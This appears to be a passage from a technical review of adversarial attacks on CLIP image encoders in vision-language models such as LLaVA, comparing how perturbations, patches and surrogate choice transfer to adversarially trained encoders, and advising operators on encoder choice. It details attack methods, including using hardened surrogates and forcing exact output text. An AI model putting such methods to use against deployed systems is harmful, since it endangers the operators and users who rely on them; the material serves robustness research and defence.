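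Huang and colleagues tested three kinds of X-Transfer's universal perturbations on FARE-2 and TeCoA-2. The usual kind changes each colour value by at most 12/255. The second has a penalty on its L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the third is a patch that replaces part of the picture. The table gives relative ASR, averaged over eight datasets. The last column is the average for the nine ordinary CLIP encoders in the main experiment, with the pool of 64 surrogates.

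| Perturbation | FARE-2 | TeCoA-2 | Ordinary encoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 12/255 per value | 13.4% | 6.6% | 75.6% |
| L2 penalty | 58.3% | 27.0% | 89.7% |
| Patch | 96.2% | 95.8% | 96.0% |

The pixel-bounded pattern mostly failed against these encoders, even though its limit was six times the one used in their training. The L2 version did much better, and the patch worked as well as it did on ordinary encoders. Huang and colleagues suggest that the L2 version and the patch did better because TeCoA and FARE train only against pixel-bounded changes.

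FARE-2 and TeCoA-2 were trained on perturbations that change each colour value by at most 2/255. Changing every value by 2/255 gives the same L2 length as changing only 1% of the values by 20/255 each, but the second perturbation is ten times the per-value limit, so training did not include it. A patch can exceed the limit by even more, since it can turn a black pixel white. It also adds new, clearly visible content to the picture, and training an encoder to ignore faint changes need not make it ignore such content.

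Some of the difference may also come from perturbation size, because the L2 and patch attacks penalize large perturbations but set no fixed limit. Huang and colleagues used a weaker penalty for larger pools of surrogates. For patches, the penalty was three times as strong with 16 surrogates as with 64. Without the sizes of the finished perturbations, we cannot use the three rows to rank the attacks at equal visibility.

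X-Transfer used no adversarially trained surrogates, so its low success rate with pixel-bounded patterns doesn't show how well an attacker could do with one.

### Attacks made on hardened encoders

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, tested transfer between image encoders in LLaVA-1.5-7B. They changed the encoder but kept the language model and the projector, the layer that passes image features to the language model. The encoders were CLIP ViT-L/14 and three adversarially trained versions of it: FARE, TeCoA and SimCLIP. FARE and SimCLIP are trained without labels.

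Wang and colleagues used plain PGD, with a budget of 4/255 and 100 steps of 1/255, to make the correct answer to a question about the picture less likely. They used 500 questions that LLaVA had answered correctly with every encoder, and counted any wrong answer after the attack as a success. Parentheses mark white-box results.

| Surrogate | CLIP | FARE | TeCoA | SimCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | (35.0%) | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
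| FARE | 2.2% | (13.8%) | 7.0% | 11.6% |
| TeCoA | 0.8% | 6.4% | (13.8%) | 6.2% |
| SimCLIP | 2.4% | 11.8% | 6.0% | (12.8%) |

Images made on ordinary CLIP fooled the adversarially trained versions on at most three of the 500 questions. Images made on one adversarially trained encoder fooled the others 6–12% of the time. These rates are low, but they are high relative to the white-box rate, which is the success rate of an attacker who has the victim's own weights. Transfer between FARE and SimCLIP reached 86–91% of that rate, and transfer to or from TeCoA reached 43–51%.

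With a budget of 16/255, images made on CLIP still succeeded less than 1% of the time against the hardened encoders. Images made on one hardened encoder succeeded against another 24–35% of the time, close to the white-box rates of 33–36%, and fooled the ordinary CLIP version 28–31% of the time. At that budget, hardening gave little or no advantage against an attacker who had a hardened surrogate.

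To find out why, Wang and colleagues compared where the models were sensitive. For each colour value, they computed the gradient of the loss and recorded +1 if it was above 0.00001, −1 if it was below −0.00001, and 0 otherwise. They called the result an adversarial sensitivity map and compared two maps by their cosine similarity, which for such maps equals

$$\frac{A - D}{\sqrt{n_1 n_2}}$$

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of non-zero entries in each map, *A* is the number of places where both maps are non-zero with the same sign, and *D* is the number where both are non-zero with different signs. If each map has 10,000 non-zero entries, and both are non-zero in 4,000 places and agree in sign in 3,000 of those, the similarity is 0.2. Wang and colleagues averaged the similarity over 100 images.

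The similarity was near zero between CLIP and each hardened encoder, and positive among the hardened encoders. The hardened encoders' sensitive areas were concentrated on the subject of the picture, while CLIP's looked like noise. This fits the gradient account of transfer. A perturbation made on CLIP depends largely on areas where a hardened encoder barely responds, while one made on a hardened encoder changes areas that also matter to the others. However, the map uses one fixed threshold for all models, so its result also depends on the size of each model's gradients.

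The high transfer may have other causes. The surrogate and the victim shared a projector and a language model, but that alone can't explain it, because images made on CLIP with the same projector and language model failed to transfer. All the encoders also have the same backbone, and FARE and TeCoA were both fine-tuned on ImageNet. Transfer was higher between FARE and SimCLIP, which suggests that similar training recipes produce similar weaknesses. The experiment doesn't show how well attacks transfer between adversarially trained encoders that started from different CLIP checkpoints.

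The absolute success rates may also be too low. Wang and colleagues' attack succeeded only 35% of the time on the original encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues used a stronger white-box attack on LLaVA with questions from the same dataset. At 4/255, it reduced accuracy from 74.5% to zero with the original CLIP encoder and from 68.3% to 30.5% with FARE-4. A better attack might therefore transfer more often.

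### The same pattern in image classifiers

Wang and colleagues found similar results in ordinary image classifiers. At 4/255, PGD images made on a standard ResNet-50 fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 only 0.4% of the time, even though the two models share an architecture. Among four adversarially trained classifiers with different architectures, transfer averaged 5.8%, about a fifth of the average white-box rate. This fraction is smaller than the one for adversarially trained CLIP encoders, which suggests that using a different backbone reduces transfer.

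They also compared PGD with OPS, the best of six specialised transfer attacks in their tests. Between hardened classifiers, OPS averaged 5.9%, about the same as PGD. They conclude that the transfer comes from shared sensitivity rather than attack design. At 16/255, however, OPS averaged 48.5% and PGD 37.2%, so attack design matters at larger budgets.

*Defense That Attacks* (2025) provides independent support. It tested eight architectures, each in a standard and a hardened version. The table gives the victims' average accuracy (%) for two versions of one surrogate, DenseNet-121.

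| Victims | Clean | Standard surrogate | Hardened surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight standard classifiers | 78.3 | 28.5 | 23.6 |
| Eight hardened classifiers | 64.3 | 49.0 | 11.2 |

The adversarially trained classifiers kept most of their accuracy on images made with the standard surrogate, but they did worse than the standard classifiers on images made with the adversarially trained surrogate. Testing an adversarially trained model only on images made with standard models can therefore make it look much safer than it is.

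The same problem affects purifiers, which clean an image before it reaches the classifier. Wang and colleagues ran PGD at 4/255 through a fast purifier built on an image generator, then tested the resulting images on eight other purifiers. The success rate ranged from 58% to 96%. Against DiffPure, it was 64%, compared with 6% for PGD that ignored purification. However, the attacker had access to the victim's classifier, so only the purifier was unknown.

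### Does a high similarity score mean the target is in the image?

After a targeted attack, researchers sometimes take an image's high similarity to the target caption as evidence that the image now contains the target. *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?* (Yang and Zhou, 2026) separates levels of evidence, from lower to higher: a high score on the attacked encoder, recognition by an unrelated model, and recognition by people.

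They attacked six encoders: CLIP ViT-B/32, four hardened versions of it (FARE, TeCoA, PMG and TRADES) and SigLIP. The attack took 20 steps towards a target caption and away from the true one. A ResNet-50 that had learned to classify ImageNet photos, without captions, acted as the judge. For a target class *a*, the judge's margin is its raw score *z_a* compared with its scores for all the other classes:

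$$m_a(x) = z_a(x) - \log\Big(\frac{1}{999}\sum_{c \neq a} e^{z_c(x)}\Big)$$

The evidence for the target is the change in this margin after the attack, minus the average change for 16 randomly chosen classes. Subtracting this average removes shifts that would have helped any class. For comparison, Yang and Zhou blended original photos half and half with real photos of the target and used the result to set a reference level of 5.37.

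The table gives the average evidence over 300 image–target pairs. The last two columns are for a budget of 64/255, which is plainly visible.

| Encoder | 4/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | Similarity to target caption | Target in judge's top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 2% |
| SigLIP | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 1% |
| FARE | 0.33 | 2.31 | 3.29 | 0.38 | 18% |
| TRADES | 0.37 | 2.87 | 4.30 | 0.32 | 21% |
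| PMG | 0.39 | 3.07 | 4.90 | 0.32 | 26% |
| TeCoA | 0.28 | 2.97 | 4.98 | 0.32 | 27% |

Ordinary CLIP reached the highest similarity, but the judge found almost no trace of the target. In a separate test at 64/255, a longer PGD attack raised CLIP's similarity from 0.49 to 0.63, while the evidence of the target fell from 0.75 to 0.61. So closeness to a target embedding does not show that the target's content can be recovered from the image.

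The similarity score is somewhat more informative for adversarially trained encoders. With FARE and TeCoA, images whose similarity rose more tended to contain more evidence, with rank correlations between 0.24 and 0.51, while with CLIP the correlation was about zero. The scores were not useful for comparing encoders, since CLIP had the highest similarity and SigLIP the lowest, and neither produced much evidence.

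Even the best hardened encoder did not reach the reference level. Yang and Zhou call the closest results inconclusive because repeating the blending test on other photos gave 4.65. The reference level is also only a convenient mark, and an attacker might need more or less evidence.

The judge was not used in the attack, so this also tests targeted transfer to a model outside the CLIP family. Hardened encoders were much better surrogates at 16/255 and above, but at 4/255 the success rates for all six encoders were close to zero. Some of the hardened encoders' advantage may come from shared data, because FARE and TeCoA trained on ImageNet photos, as the judge did. Yang and Zhou also caution that they compared released checkpoints, which differ in other ways besides hardening.

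### Choosing an encoder

An operator who mainly expects images made on ordinary CLIP could consider a hardened encoder. Of the four in the first table, FARE-2 seems the best starting point if ordinary accuracy matters most, though its result on satellite photos is a reason to check it on the operator's own task. TeCoA-2 resisted universal perturbations better. For a chat model, FARE-4 and TeCoA-4 offer more protection against an attacker who wants an exact sentence. When Schlarmann and colleagues gave the attacker the weights and 10,000 steps at 4/255, LLaVA produced the chosen text every time with the original encoder and never with FARE-4 or TeCoA-4.

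Fu and colleagues found that perturbations made against one ordinary CLIP model often fail against others, so adversarial training could replace one weakness with another that more models share. In *Trustworthy Foundation Models via Integrating Context*, Mao and Yang (2023) warned that CLIP could become a single point of failure because so many chat models depend on it. If many operators adopted the same hardened checkpoint, an attacker could download it and have white-box access to the encoder in all of their systems.

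Using a different public checkpoint from the attacker's gives only partial protection. In the LLaVA test at 4/255, attacks transferred between adversarially trained encoders had about half the white-box success rate when either the surrogate or the target was TeCoA. The drop was much smaller between FARE and SimCLIP. Wang and colleagues also warn that switching randomly between defences may fail if the defences share weaknesses. They recommend training defences to have different vulnerabilities and to be individually robust.

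Many current adversarial training methods tie the new encoder to the original. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how FARE matches the original's embeddings, PMG-AFT matches its predictions and AdvFLYP matches both. This preserves accuracy but may make the encoders more alike. Adversarially training a different backbone, or using other training data as ΔCLIP does, could produce weaknesses that overlap less with the original's, but an operator would need to measure transfer between the encoders before relying on this.

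Such a test should include images made on ordinary CLIP and on every public hardened encoder that an attacker might use. It should also include patches, which neither TeCoA nor FARE protected against at all. If attackers can change the captions too, hardening the image encoder is not enough. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) also hardens CLIP's text encoder, but it trains the two encoders separately and does not test attacks that optimise image and text together.
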